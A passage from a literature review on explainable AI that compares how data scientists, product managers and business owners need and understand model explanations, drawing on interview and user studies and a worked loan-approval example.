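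The image display in LungX was useful to more than one role. After discussions with clinicians, the company replaced its heat maps, which color the areas of an image that influenced the result, with red boxes around suspected abnormalities. Developers used the display to check that the model had marked the right places. The chief technology officer expected radiologists to ask why the software reported a 95% probability of fluid around a lung, and the box would show them where to look.

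The boxes show where the model has found something but not how certain it is, and the screen left out the probability. The medical annotator wanted to know the threshold at which the model classified an image as abnormal, in order to consider it when making a diagnosis. The chief executive stressed the importance of knowing who was liable for a decision, which markings on an X-ray cannot show.

Hospitals had not yet tested LungX, so the researchers did not interview hospital clinicians or patients. The reported needs of these two groups are mostly what the start-up's staff expected them to be, although some of the staff were doctors.

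### Explaining models to business teams

Technical staff elsewhere also found business audiences difficult. For *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?*, Habiba, Habib and colleagues (2024) interviewed 14 practitioners from 11 companies, nine of them German, for 35 to 55 minutes each. Nine participants worked for AI suppliers and four in the car industry. Eight were data scientists, and the others were architects, engineers and specialists in data, ethics or safety.

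These practitioners used SHAP and LIME to explain models to technical colleagues and sometimes to legal staff, but they had no standard method for end users. Ten of the 14 had trouble explaining models to non-technical people. One data scientist in e-commerce built separate dashboards for different audiences. Nine worried that explanations could compromise security or privacy. In car insurance, for example, fraudsters could learn to avoid detection from a detailed explanation of why a claim looked fraudulent.

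No product manager or business owner took part in that study. For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026) interviewed 20 finance professionals between April and November 2025, some of them in roles closer to these. Seven managed technical projects, six worked in leadership or strategy, and two were non-technical managers. Only two of the six in leadership or strategy worked at banks. The other four were at AI vendors or a consultancy, so even here few participants resembled the bank's head of lending.

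Each participant ranked accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed, and then explained the order. Most treated accuracy and compliance as conditions that a system had to meet before anything else mattered. Ease of understanding affected whether anyone would adopt the system. A participant who had developed a credit model and managed the project said, "if I cannot communicate what I'm doing [...] no one will consume it."

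He had shown SHAP plots to a business team, who could not follow them because, he said, "They were so used to the regression coefficients." In a simple regression model, a coefficient is a single number that applies to every applicant, so each extra $1,000 of debt might raise everyone's risk score by the same amount. A SHAP value for debt differs from one applicant to the next. The team was therefore comfortable with numbers, but may have missed a familiar global explanation. He sorted the features by whether their relationship with the score was linear, inverse or complex. This worked because it presented the same evidence as the general patterns the team was used to seeing.

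Another participant, who certified AI systems, said explanations need more detail the further back they trace a decision. A customer may need to hear only that they were refused because their balance is too low, but an auditor or developer who traces the refusal through earlier steps needs a more technical account of each one.

The stage of the project affected how fast an explanation had to be. One project manager said that during development, his team could start a calculation in the evening and collect the result the next morning. That is far too slow once staff are using the system with customers waiting. Another project manager warned that nobody would use a tool that took an hour to respond. A method that suits data scientists during development may therefore be impractical after deployment, even if everyone understands its results.

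### Language models and the word "explainability"

*Understanding Stakeholders' Perceptions and Needs Across the LLM Supply Chain* (Balayn, Corti and colleagues, 2024) is the largest of these interview studies and covers the most roles. The researchers interviewed 71 people connected with ten private organizations, for about 45 minutes each. The interviewees all developed or used large language models, and included engineers, designers, product managers, business analysts, customer-service and legal staff, and end users without AI expertise. The interviewers asked about people's daily work and their concerns about harm before asking what "explainability" and "transparency" meant to them.

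| Information | Share who raised it |
|---|---|
| Decisions made in designing the model | 53% |
| The system's rationale for an output | 47% |
| A basic explanation of the language model | 24% |
| The model's limits | 22% |
| How the company handles customer data | 20% |
| Explanation of an output by the input and other information used | 20% |
| Confidence in each output | 2% |

Explaining an output by its input, the item closest to feature attribution, came up less than half as often as design decisions. The shares are only a rough guide. They cannot all be percentages of 71 people, since one person would be about 1% and two about 3%, yet four items in the full list are listed at 2%. The analysis probably covers a smaller group. All the end users in it wanted to know who had created the model, but this was also only 2% of the total, so "all" may mean one person.

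The roles differ more clearly in what people said they would do with the information. Developers, researchers and quality assessors wanted technical details, such as design decisions and confidence scores, to choose a model, debug the system or look for possible harms. Designers wanted to give customers guidelines for responsible use. Both designers and product managers emphasized telling customers the essential facts to win their support, and showing ethics reviewers that the company handled customer data properly. End users wanted to know about the company behind the product to judge whether to trust it. Much of what product managers asked for was therefore information to pass on to other people, and its usefulness depends on what those people need to know.

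Participants often used "explainability", "transparency" and "accountability" without saying what they meant, and distinguished them only when the interviewer asked. Some researchers thought of explainability only as a set of algorithms. One participant believed that making a system transparent would necessarily make it fair. A product manager who asks for "explainability" might therefore want a list of known limits but receive a chart of feature attributions.

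The wording of interview questions also affects what researchers find out. AI developers told Balayn and colleagues that they needed to know which customers' data they had the right to use for training and testing. They did not mention this when discussing explainability, so interviews limited to that topic would have missed it.

### When a company rents its model

Many businesses send text over the internet to a language model that another company owns and runs, and pay for each response. A data scientist at such a business usually cannot inspect the model's internal numbers, so the tool that one TechCorp researcher used to locate bias inside a network would not work. LIME can still work because it uses only the model's responses to altered inputs, but the business must pay for each of those responses. A project manager at one of the banks told Evite and colleagues that staff there already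 watched the number of requests closely.

Choosing a model also raises different questions from building one. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* surveyed builders about two tasks, first an everyday information task and then choosing between AI models for their organization. For each, they selected the three kinds of information that would help most. The share who chose at least one item about governance, such as independent audits, training data or privacy policies, rose from 56% to 77%, and the share who wanted to know the limits on a model's use rose from 15% to 38%. Policymakers also had two tasks, but both involved judging a chatbot's answer, and their choices changed little. The builders' jobs were the same in both tasks, so the change must have come from the decision they were making.

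The information a business needs may be spread across several companies. Balayn and colleagues give the example of a company that adapts another firm's model and sells the result to a third. The adapting company's researchers want to know what data the original model learned from, and its lawyers want to know whether the model's owner collected that data legally. The customer's quality team needs explanations of the finished system's outputs. Information about a system's users can also be missing. Quality assessors wanted to know who would use their system so that they could test it for social bias, but they had no way to find out.

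*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) describes a similar chain under the European Union's AI Act. The model's provider gives documentation to the firm that builds the recruitment software, and that firm gives instructions to the human resources department that uses it. If a rejected applicant asks for an explanation, the department must be able to describe the main elements of the decision. The head of human resources is the business owner in this case, and can explain the software's part in the decision only as far as the information from the two suppliers allows.

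*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan and Klyman, 2025) found that model developers tend to publish test results for capabilities and risks, but disclose less about their testing methods and any overlap between training and test data. A model that was trained on the test questions may perform better on the test than on a client's own work, so a product manager who quotes the published score could unknowingly promise the client too much.

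### AI agents

AI agents are systems that carry out tasks in several steps, often by using other software or passing work to other agents. *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (Naik, Passi and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 13 employees of one large technology company who had built systems of several agents and used them in their own work. Eight had technical jobs, and five had other roles, such as product manager or designer.

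Some participants thought developers should see the inner workings so they could find faults, while users needed summaries and a clear idea of what the system could not do. One remarked that companies list everything a new product can do but very rarely what it can't. Another wanted both developers and users to be able to follow the agents' communication step by step. Because these participants were both builders and users, the same person could need the full log and the short summary at different times.

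That study excluded senior executives, but Elsayed and Jones (2026), in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, surveyed 370 executives involved in AI governance and interviewed ten practitioners and experts in the field. Both work for Credo AI, which sells governance software and so benefits if executives worry about AI governance. About 80% of the executives rated automatic blocks on agents that break company policy as critical or highly critical, and 76% said the same of audit trails that show an agent's logic and sources.

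The interviewees first wanted a list of the company's agents and their owners. Employees without technical training can now create agents themselves, and some companies have thousands that nobody monitors. The interviewees were also concerned about permissions, because an employee who is allowed to see patient records can create an agent with the same access and share it with a colleague who isn't. A feature attribution would not reveal this problem. Elsayed and Jones propose a standard card for each agent. Executives could use it to look up the agent's owner and level of risk, and security staff could use it to check the agent's permissions.

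Most existing tools for tracking what agents do are again built for engineers. *XAgen* (2025) describes commercial dashboards that show running time, error rates and the amount of text processed, and suggests that product managers and domain experts may need something else. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) finds that research on recording agents' behavior similarly serves the people who operate agents better than it serves independent reviewers. None of the studies of trading agents it examined recorded everything needed to reconstruct a decision, so a model validator at a bank could not fully check why such an agent had bought or sold. Bhatt and colleagues found something similar in 2020 for older kinds of model.

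### What people ask for and what helps them

Interviews can reveal needs that researchers would not think to include in a questionnaire, such as the need to know whose permissions an agent has. People at a manufacturer, a medical start-up and several banks gave similar reports, so the differences between roles are probably not unique to TechCorp. But most of the evidence about customers and end users comes from other people rather than from them directly.

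| Study | Who spoke | Whose needs others described |
|---|---|---|
| Decker and colleagues | Data scientists, managers, salespeople, technicians | Customers, most end users |
| Gerlings and colleagues | Start-up staff, including the product owner | Hospital clinicians, patients |
| Habiba and colleagues | Data scientists and other technical or specialist staff | Business teams, end users |
| Evite and colleagues | Project managers, leaders, analysts, a developer | Bank customers, some business teams |
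| Balayn and colleagues | Engineers, designers, product managers, legal staff, end users | Customers of the participants' companies |
| Naik and colleagues | Builders who also used their systems | Users who had built nothing |

How researchers ask questions can influence the answers. Decker and colleagues started from hypotheses, including that explainable AI "bridges gaps in cross-functional teams", and this may have made supporting examples easier to notice. Habiba and colleagues showed participants slides about explainability and software requirements just before each interview. One participant in the finance study suggested that an item might rank last only because of how the interviewer presented the options.

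People may also fail to mention something they need. Several people who deployed AI systems told Balayn and colleagues that they did not know what harm the systems could cause, so they could not ask for information about it. Many items that earlier research had identified did not come up in any of the interviews. Balayn and colleagues conclude that rules on explanation cannot rest only on what people say they need. Evite and colleagues add that interviews may miss failures that nobody talks about, such as abandoned projects.

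An explanation may not help people even when they have clearly said they need it. Schott, Hienert and Kern (2026), in *Transparent by Design, Usable in Practice?*, watched seven people use a chatbot to search for laptops. Several liked the idea of being told how the chatbot had ranked the laptops, but that explanation caused the most severe usability problem in the study. A head of lending might ask for a plain-language summary, be pleased with it and still choose a poor cut-off for loans. To find out whether the summary helps, researchers would have to compare decisions made with and without it, and check those decisions against records of which borrowers later repaid.

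## Evidence that job titles predict explanation needs poorly

A study that sorts its answers by role is likely to report differences between roles, even if people within each role differ just as much. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of empirical studies, describes two common ways to group people who need explanations, by role and by expertise (for example, AI experts and novices). In the role-based scheme it summarizes, business owners need to assess what a system can do and whether it complies with regulations.

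Two works challenge the use of job titles to predict what explanations people need. In one, an interview study, people in different roles wanted many of the same things. The other argues that role is too crude a guide because it combines what people know with what they are trying to do.

### Professionals with several roles each

*Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 18 mid-career and senior professionals who had built or used AI or autonomous systems. The interviews averaged 23 minutes and followed seven planned questions, such as what they needed to know about an AI system to fulfill their responsibilities properly. The researchers had expected everyone to want explanations, and better ones than they usually got.

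Most participants could not be tied to one role. According to the description of the sample, all but two had experience in more than one role, but according to the results section, all of them did. Four called themselves end users, although that was not their main job at the time. A participant could therefore answer one question as a developer and the next as a former user.

People in different roles also sometimes wanted the same explanations. Hoffman and colleagues call these shared needs "role clusters". Lawyers and contracting staff had similar needs, and end users and policy analysts both wanted to understand edge cases, the unusual situations in which a system reaches its limits. Participants asked more about the data than about the inner workings of the AI, and particularly wanted to know whether the training data matched the situation in which they would use the system. They also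 talked more about how a system worked overall than about why it had made a particular decision, although most explanation software addresses single decisions.

Many participants preferred finding things out for themselves to receiving a prepared explanation. One, who sometimes had to present a model's answers to a commander, changed one input at a time to see what happened and checked the result against a separate analysis. The same participant also found it very helpful to sit and work with the developers, because a friendly relationship made it easier "to ask a lot of dumb questions". If this is typical, an hour with the data scientist might help both the product manager and the head of lending more than a separate dashboard for each.

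### How many wanted an explanation?

Hoffman and colleagues give different figures for how many participants wanted explanations. According to the abstract, only about half said they always wanted explanations or needed better ones, and in the discussion, half were interested in receiving them. In the results, however, only three of the 18 explicitly said they wanted to know how the AI works, and four said they did not care or did not need to know.

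The figures may count different things, since a person can be indifferent to the algorithm and still want to know about the training data. When the interviewer asked whether more knowledge would have helped in past experiences, several people outside the group of three emphatically said yes. Two participants said both that technical detail was unnecessary and that it was sometimes necessary, but these statements may not conflict, because both counts include remarks about what other people need. Thirteen of the 18 participants talked about other people's needs, so part of this evidence is second-hand too. The interviews show that some experienced professionals did not want an explanation of how the AI worked, but they are a poor basis for estimating how many.

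### The Playbook

The team turned its findings into a "Playbook" for developers, which lists the needs of nine groups, from lawyers to trainers. These needs include explanations and "access requirements", the people and facilities a group must be able to reach. The table compares three groups close to the roles in the loan example. Program managers run development projects and share some of a product manager's work. Procurement staff buy systems, as the bank's head of lending might.

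| Need | Program manager or team lead | Contracting and procurement | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the system works overall | Yes | Yes, including its architecture | Not listed |
| Data | What data the system takes in, and assumptions about them | Training data, data quality, and fit with the data in actual use | Whether more data would be worth having |
| Limits | Strengths, weaknesses and the conditions in which it works | Biases, assumptions and the conditions in which it works | Not listed |
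| Confidence | Not listed | Whether the system suits the questions being asked | Not listed |
| Connection to other systems | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
| Access to people | Engineers, experts in the work, trusted vendors, group discussions | Engineers, experts in the work, trusted vendors | Not listed |
| Trying things out | Not listed | Not listed | Realistic use cases, and a chance to change inputs and see the outputs |

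The needs of program managers and procurement staff overlap so much that one document on how the system works, its data and its limits could serve both groups. Both also wanted vendors who do not "dumb things down". The developers' entry has little in common with theirs, but it lists only three items, so a need's absence from it is weak evidence that developers lack that need. Elsewhere in the paper, Hoffman and colleagues say that developers wanted access to people experienced in the work the AI would support. Developers also wanted to experiment with inputs, and end users similarly wanted to explore the system by "poking around".

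The Playbook also records differences within groups. It cautions that some program managers will need the details of the algorithms, and that end users sometimes don't care how a system works but often want better explanations than they get. Giving every program manager the same summary would therefore leave some without the detail they need.

Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025), in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, draw on these interviews to question whether distinct groups of stakeholders exist. They note that the participants took the viewpoint of different roles at different times, including roles they did not hold. They propose a single scoresheet for any system, which records, among other things, whether people can reach the developers and trusted experts in the field.

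### Separating what people know from what they need

In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) make a theoretical case against classifying people by role. They argue that a category such as "model consumer" can include both a doctor and a patient, who need different explanations because their medical knowledge differs. A person's needs can also change as they become familiar with a model, even if their role does not. Sorting people from novice to expert instead of by role overlooks knowledge gained from experience.

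They therefore describe what a person knows separately from what the person needs. Knowledge has three types. Formal knowledge is theory learned through long education. Instrumental knowledge is the ability to apply theory, gained by practicing with tools. Personal knowledge comes from lived experience, includes a person's values, and is hard to write down.

Each type can occur in three contexts: machine learning, the data domain (the subject the data describe) and the milieu (the physical and social surroundings in which people use the system). Applied to the loan model, the scheme might look like this:

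| Context | Formal | Instrumental | Personal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | The mathematics of training a model | Using standard modeling software | Tricks for choosing good features |
| Data domain | Theories of credit risk | Reading an applicant's file | Memories of borrowers who unexpectedly defaulted |
| Milieu | Research on discrimination in housing | Familiarity with other automated services | Having been refused a loan |

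Needs have three levels. At the top are two long-term goals, understanding the model and trusting it, which almost everyone shares to some extent. Below them are seven shorter-term objectives:

- debug or improve the model
- comply with standards or regulations
- decide how to act on an output
- justify an action that the output influenced
- understand how one's own data are being used
- learn about the subject
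- contest a decision

At the bottom are five tasks that a person can carry out directly:

- judge whether a given prediction is reliable
- detect mistaken, discriminatory or arbitrary behavior
- find out what information the model uses
- understand how different factors influence the output
- learn the model's strengths and limits

One task can serve several objectives. Detecting discrimination, for example, can help an applicant contest a refusal, a model validator check compliance and a head of lending decide whether to act on the model's estimates. A method such as a counterfactual explanation is a way of carrying out a task, so the choice of method comes last, after the person's knowledge and objective are clear. Suresh and colleagues also indicate roughly when in a project each objective typically arises. They avoided a precise order because people associate particular roles with particular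 stages, and they were concerned that it would bring back the old categories.

To test the scheme, at least two of the researchers coded each of 58 papers on interpretability. The scheme's vocabulary covered nearly all the people and needs in these papers. The exceptions included a company's wish to persuade its users. The researchers did not test whether people make better decisions when a company tailors explanations to their knowledge.

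The scheme can also be hard to apply. In the text, Suresh and colleagues class product managers as having instrumental knowledge of the data domain, but their table of coded papers lists product managers under instrumental knowledge of the milieu. Either could be right for a particular product manager, so the job title alone is not enough to classify someone.

### Two product managers with the same title

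Suppose the software company employs two product managers, Petra and Colin. Petra has a statistics degree and used to build models, but has never worked in lending. Colin was a loan officer for ten years, but has never trained a model. Both must tell the bank which applicants the model handles badly, so they share an objective (deciding how to act on the model's outputs) and a task (learning its strengths and limits).

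In testing, the model misjudged 10% of all applicants but 10 of the 40 seasonal workers, or 25%. Petra can see that 40 people is a small sample, so the true error rate for seasonal workers could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 40%. But she may have no idea why the model would misjudge them more often. Colin may recognize from the ten files that these applicants' incomes drop every winter and recover every spring, and suspect that the model treats the drop as a sign of trouble. But he might also quote the 25% to the bank as an established fact.

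The same test results can serve both Petra and Colin if she also gets a note about seasonal income and he gets one about sample size. If the bank then asks Petra to justify one applicant's refusal, she needs different evidence, showing what influenced that output, even though her title and knowledge haven't changed. Colin would need the same evidence if the bank asked him. In this example, the task determines which evidence is relevant, and knowledge mostly affects what has to accompany it.

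### Differences within one role

People who shared a role also differed in how much they would do to learn about an AI system. In *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 users of Merlin, an app that identifies birds from photos and sound recordings, chosen to vary widely in their knowledge of birds and AI. In a survey, most were curious about almost every aspect of the system. But when interviewers asked how much effort they would make to find out, only some of those with a strong AI background or an unusual interest in birds were willing to make much. One AI developer wanted to get data and experiment, while a participant who knew little about AI preferred not to "ruin the mystique".

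All 20 participants, however, wanted information that would help them get better results from the app, such as when to trust an identification or how to take a more useful photo. They had this need in common because they shared a task, while their backgrounds affected how much more they wanted to know. This finding from a hobby app may not apply to a bank, where people may have to learn about a model whether or not it interests them.

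Knowledge is not always a useful basis for tailoring explanations either. In *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024), 149 people checked comments that an AI system had classified as toxic or non-toxic, using LIME explanations that listed the ten words that had mattered most to each classification. Participants' self-rated AI experience did not predict how much they engaged with the system, how well they understood it or how much they trusted it. Older participants and those who scored higher on openness, a personality trait, did somewhat worse on a test of understanding.

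Nearly all the participants rated their AI experience between 1 and 4 on a scale from 0 to 10, so the result is little evidence about the gap between a data scientist and a head of lending. It suggests that a company would gain little by adjusting explanations to small differences in AI experience. Larger differences can matter a great deal, as when TechCorp's financial client transferred its model from data scientists to IT operations staff.

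### The case for keeping roles

Roles could still shape explanation needs despite most of this evidence, because a role is different from a job title. Tomsett and colleagues define roles by what people do with a system, and expect those roles to shape their goals. A loan applicant may want to know how to get a lower risk score, while the lender may worry that applicants could use this information to game the system. They would want different things even if they had the same knowledge. Hong and colleagues similarly conclude from their interviews that interpretability depends on people's roles in the organization, and that people in those roles negotiate it among themselves.

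Hoffman and colleagues reject fixed groups based on professional identity, but they still consider a person's current role critical to what that person needs explained. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* also warns that professional titles can separate people who share a goal, but it keeps four groups (developers, operators, validators and the people whom decisions affect) because each has its own constraints and forms of accountability. Its table rates developers as having low knowledge of the subject and operators, such as doctors, as having low technical knowledge. These are reasonable first guesses, but the first would be wrong for a developer who trained as a doctor.

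Roles also have the practical advantage of being easier to identify than knowledge. A company can look up who sets the approval cut-off, and that person needs to know how many defaults a higher cut-off would cause, whether or not they understand statistics. To learn what the person already knows, the company has to ask or test them. Suresh and colleagues admit that personal knowledge is especially hard for researchers to observe. Question-led design avoids some of this difficulty by asking people what they want to know before choosing an explanation, but someone has to ask again whenever the task changes.

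Some evidence suggests that roles predict which formats people prefer. In a survey for *Optimizing Data Delivery* (2024), people in decision-making roles strongly preferred tables, while analysts had the strongest preference for charts of any group. The association between role and preference was statistically significant. But the survey asked only what people liked, and someone who likes tables, such as a head of lending, may still misread them.

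The sample in Hoffman and colleagues' study also limits its strength as evidence against using roles to predict explanation needs. Many of the participants had worked on military or intelligence systems, such as command and control, and the US defense research agency DARPA funded the work. All 18 had postgraduate degrees and experience with AI, and the researchers recruited them through professional contacts. People who have moved between development, evaluation and management are likely to have overlapping needs. A head of lending who has spent their career in banking may have much less in common with a data scientist. The study is good evidence that job titles can mislead, especially among senior technical staff, but it cannot show how often this happens in an ordinary business.

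### Comparing variation within and between roles

To settle the dispute, researchers would need to measure how much people differ within each role as well as how much the roles differ on average. Suppose 40 data scientists, 40 product managers and 40 business owners rate the usefulness of an explanation from 1 to 7, and the averages for the three roles are 3, 4 and 5. With groups of equal size, the share of the variation that role accounts for is

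share = V_between / (V_between + V_within)

where V_between is the variance of the three averages and V_within is the average variance inside a role. Here V_between is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3, or about 0.67. If ratings within each role have a standard deviation of 0.5, V_within is 0.25 and role accounts for 73% of the variation. Knowing someone's role would then be a good guide to their rating. If the standard deviation is 2, V_within is 4 and the share falls to 14%, so many business owners would rate the explanation lower than many data scientists did. The difference between roles would be statistically significant in both cases, which is why a significant association, like the one in *Optimizing Data Delivery*, cannot show that role is a good basis for tailoring.

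Tailoring explanations by role is worthwhile only if different explanations work best for different roles. Role could account for a large share of the variation in ratings even if this were not the case. If business owners rated every explanation one point higher than data scientists did, role would predict the ratings, but both groups could still have the same favorite.

The studies described here do not allow this comparison. Hoffman and colleagues had 18 participants for nine groups, and Kim and colleagues studied only one role. *XAI-Arena* (2026) compared roles directly, but used ratings from simulated people. For interpretability, the simulated developer's ratings averaged 1.51 points above the simulated end user's, the data scientist's 1.21 and the manager's 1.12. The three workplace roles thus differed less from one another than from the end user. But simulated managers may reflect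 common assumptions about managers, and their ratings cannot be used to measure how much real managers differ from one another.

A better study would also separate role from task and knowledge. Researchers could give data scientists, product managers and business owners the same decision, such as whether to approve the loan model for seasonal workers, then a second one. They would test everyone's knowledge of statistics and lending beforehand, vary the explanation, and score the decisions against what borrowers later did. If the best explanation depended on the decision and people's test scores, and role added nothing beyond these, Suresh and colleagues would be right. If role still made a difference among people with the same decision and similar knowledge, companies would have a reason to tailor explanations to role.

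## Tests that show the same explanation to different groups

Some researchers have gone beyond asking people what they need and have shown people with different backgrounds the same explanation. These tests measure three outcomes, which papers often merge:

- **Preference** is which explanation people like, trust or rate as useful.
- **Comprehension** is whether they can say correctly what an explanation shows, or use it to predict what the model will do.
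- **Decision quality** is whether the explanation leads them to better decisions, judged against a known answer or a later result.

A person can like an explanation but misunderstand it, or understand it and still make a poor decision. Suppose the software company's product manager sees the chart for the loan applicant, with 0.14 for debt and 0.06 for income. She may like the chart but think it means that 14% of people with such debts default. Or she may correctly read 0.14 as part of the difference from the reference applicant and still promise the bank too much, because the chart does not show how often the model is wrong.

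### What people prefer

*The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared 96 undergraduates on an AI course with 83 crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online. The crowd workers knew nothing about AI or programming, but the two groups were similar in age and education. Participants imagined being stranded on another planet and watched videos of three robots crossing boulders and lava to fetch food. The robots made identical moves and differed only in their commentary. The first gave a reason for each move in plain language. The second only announced each move, for example "I will move right". The third displayed a row of unlabeled numbers, its estimates of how good each possible move was, which showed the move it rated highest but not the reason for that rating.

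Participants ranked the robots on how understandable, intelligent and friendly they seemed, how much confidence they inspired, and whether they deserved a second chance after failing. Across all five rankings, the robot that gave reasons came first, and its ranking did not differ significantly between the groups. But the AI students gave the robot with the numbers a higher ranking than the crowd workers did, with an odds ratio of about 2.15. At that ratio, if 20% of crowd workers had preferred that robot to another, about 35% of AI students would have.

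The gap was widest for understandability, where the AI students' odds of ranking the numbers higher were almost nine times the crowd workers'. Yet only a small minority of the students worked out that the robot was choosing the move with the highest number. Many of the others believed they could use the numbers to debug the robot, even though they did not know what the numbers meant. Some crowd workers also took the numbers as a sign of intelligence because they could not understand them. A software company could therefore impress both its data scientist and the head of lending with the same table of figures, even if neither learned anything from it.

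*Explaining AI Without Code* (Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations in DashAI, software for training models without programming. Ten novices and ten machine-learning experts used three explanation methods. One plots how the predicted probability changes as a single feature changes. Another ranks features by how much the model's performance drops when the software shuffles their values. The third, a version of SHAP, explains individual predictions.

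Novices tended to rate the explanations more highly than experts, who more often found them incomplete or lacking in detail. The study had so few people that this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.082, above the usual limit of 0.05). Novices also reported more trust, but the answers to the trust questionnaire were not very consistent with one another. Abarca and colleagues conclude that the explanations improved people's confidence in the system, but the study had no comparison group that received no explanations.

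Many studies still collect only ratings like these. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) measured perceived understanding and trust. Perceived understanding is a person's own judgment of how well they understand, so the AI students who thought they could debug a robot from unlabeled numbers would have scored well on it.

### What mushroom experts and students understood

Researchers can study comprehension more directly by asking people to think aloud as they work through an explanation. Bobek, Rak and colleagues (2024) did this in *User-centric evaluation of explainability of AI with and for humans*, with 39 people and a model that classifies mushrooms as edible or inedible. The participants were 13 mushroom experts, eight students skilled in data analysis, and 18 students of social sciences and humanities (Bobek, Korycińska and colleagues, 2024, *Dataset resulting from the user study on comprehensibility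 of explainable AI algorithms*).

All of them saw the same 14 slides, which began with statistics about the data and went on to SHAP charts, a LIME chart averaged over many mushrooms, rules from a method called Anchor, and a counterfactual. One rule slide listed conditions under which the model would classify a mushroom as edible with 97.2% certainty. The counterfactual slide listed the features of one poisonous mushroom and the changes that would make the model call it edible. For each slide, the interviewer asked them what it showed about telling edible mushrooms from inedible or poisonous ones.

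Students with little knowledge of mushrooms treated the slides as a source of knowledge but found that they did not provide enough. They could describe a chart but could not connect it to the data or to real mushrooms, and skill in reading charts made little difference. Some trusted the AI so much that they gave up views about mushrooms that they had described as well informed. Others assumed that specialists had checked the data, or suspected that ChatGPT had made the data up.

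The experts used the slides to judge the model against what they already knew. All 13 said that whether a mushroom is poisonous depends on its species, whereas the slides described features such as cap diameter and stalk height. About 77% speculated about how the model had identified species or how better data could improve it. Experts sometimes stopped interpreting a slide and talked about mushroom biology instead. Bobek and colleagues call this "omission" and found two reasons for it. Some experts could not read the chart and relied on what they knew, while others understood enough to decide it was useless for identifying a mushroom.

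An expert may ignore a chart because they can't read it or because they think the model used the wrong information. A designer who saw only that the expert had ignored it could easily confuse these reasons, but a clearer chart might help only with the first. A head of lending might similarly ignore a SHAP chart because it is confusing, or because the model doesn't account for a factory closure that will soon put many borrowers out of work.

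The experts' doubts about the model were reasonable, even though it was right 99.97% of the time. Its data covered 61,069 specimens from 173 species, but some of the specimens were hypothetical mushrooms that a computer had generated from descriptions in a book. A model can do very well on such data and still make dangerous mistakes in a forest. The same explanation drew useful feedback from both groups. The experts' complaints would have helped a data scientist choose better data, while the students mostly suggested improvements to the slides, such as legends, titles and clearer colors.

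In a questionnaire, the humanities and social science students rated the explanations as rather incomprehensible, while the data-skilled students and the experts found them rather understandable. But according to Bobek and colleagues, the experts did not try to understand how the model had produced its results. Most people in every group said the explanations were the most difficult data visualizations they had ever seen.

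The researchers coded what people said and compared how often each theme came up. They did not test people with right-or-wrong questions, so the results are better evidence of how the groups approached the slides than of how accurately they understood them. The interviewers also taught at the students' university, which may have made the students more reluctant to criticize.

### Data scientists misread their own tools

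An early test found that many data scientists misread SHAP, although they might seem the group least likely to do so. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, gave 11 data scientists and other machine-learning staff at a large technology company a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Each participant used either SHAP or a tool that displayed a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate effect for each feature, so a person can inspect each effect as a curve.

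The researchers built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, as poorly written software might do when ages are missing. This made predicted income jump at 38. Only four of the 11 participants noticed anything wrong, although the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. One participant saw the jump and remarked, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". Another problem was that three labels for federal employees meant the same thing, which only one participant noticed.

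On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Some trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available.

Kaur and colleagues then asked 197 people with machine-learning experience what the axes of each chart represented, including the one that showed the score. For charts explaining a single prediction, 5.6% described the score axis accurately, and for the other charts only 1.9% did. Roughly half did not understand it at all, and many of these thought it showed the model's predictions. Participants had received a tutorial on their tool. Those using the GAM answered factual questions about the charts more accurately than those using SHAP, but the two tools explained different models, so the charts may not have been the only cause.

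These results are from 2020, and tools and training may have improved since. But they are a reason not to assume that data scientists read explanations correctly. If the software company's data scientist misreads a chart and the product manager puts that reading into plain language for the bank, the bank will get an explanation that is clear but wrong.

### The best format depends on the task

*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) tests comprehension more strictly, because every answer was either right or wrong. The study had 340 online participants, who each studied a model that classified either mushrooms or wines. Some saw rules as a decision tree, some saw weights (numbers to multiply by each feature before adding up the results), and others saw a mixture of the two. Everyone first predicted the model's output in 40 cases, with feedback, and then had 40 attempts to change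 the output by altering one feature. In some cases the explanation was on the screen, and in others they had to rely on memory.

For mushrooms, participants who could see the rules predicted the output correctly 78.7% of the time, compared with 65.6% for those who could see the weights. Guessing would have been correct 50% of the time. When the rules were hidden, accuracy fell to 63.9%, but hiding the weights made no significant difference. For wines, participants working from memory did better if they had learned the weights (72.3%) rather than the rules (63.9%).

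Changing the output was harder. For wines, participants succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with rules, while for mushrooms the difference was not significant. The complexity of the explanations had no significant effect in either task, so a shorter explanation will not necessarily be easier to use.

An earlier round of interviews with 24 students suggests why rules were hard to remember. To follow a decision tree, a person has to remember every feature and threshold on the path, and several students mixed these up. With weights, they could remember roughly which features raised or lowered the result. When they had to change the output, some repeated a change they had made before, although it might not work for the new case.

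In the loan example, a loan officer who has the screen open might do better with rules, while a head of lending who must recall how the model works during a meeting might do better with weights. That difference would come from where they use the explanation, not from their job titles. The study compared formats and tasks, not roles. It also excluded 300 people who failed a comprehension check, so the explanations may be harder for the general public than these figures indicate.

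The students in the study by Bobek and colleagues also liked rules. When asked to rearrange the slides and discard any that did not help, none discarded the rule slides. Both studies used the same mushroom data, for which rules worked well. For wines, people who preferred rules could have ended up with the less effective explanation.

### What people decide

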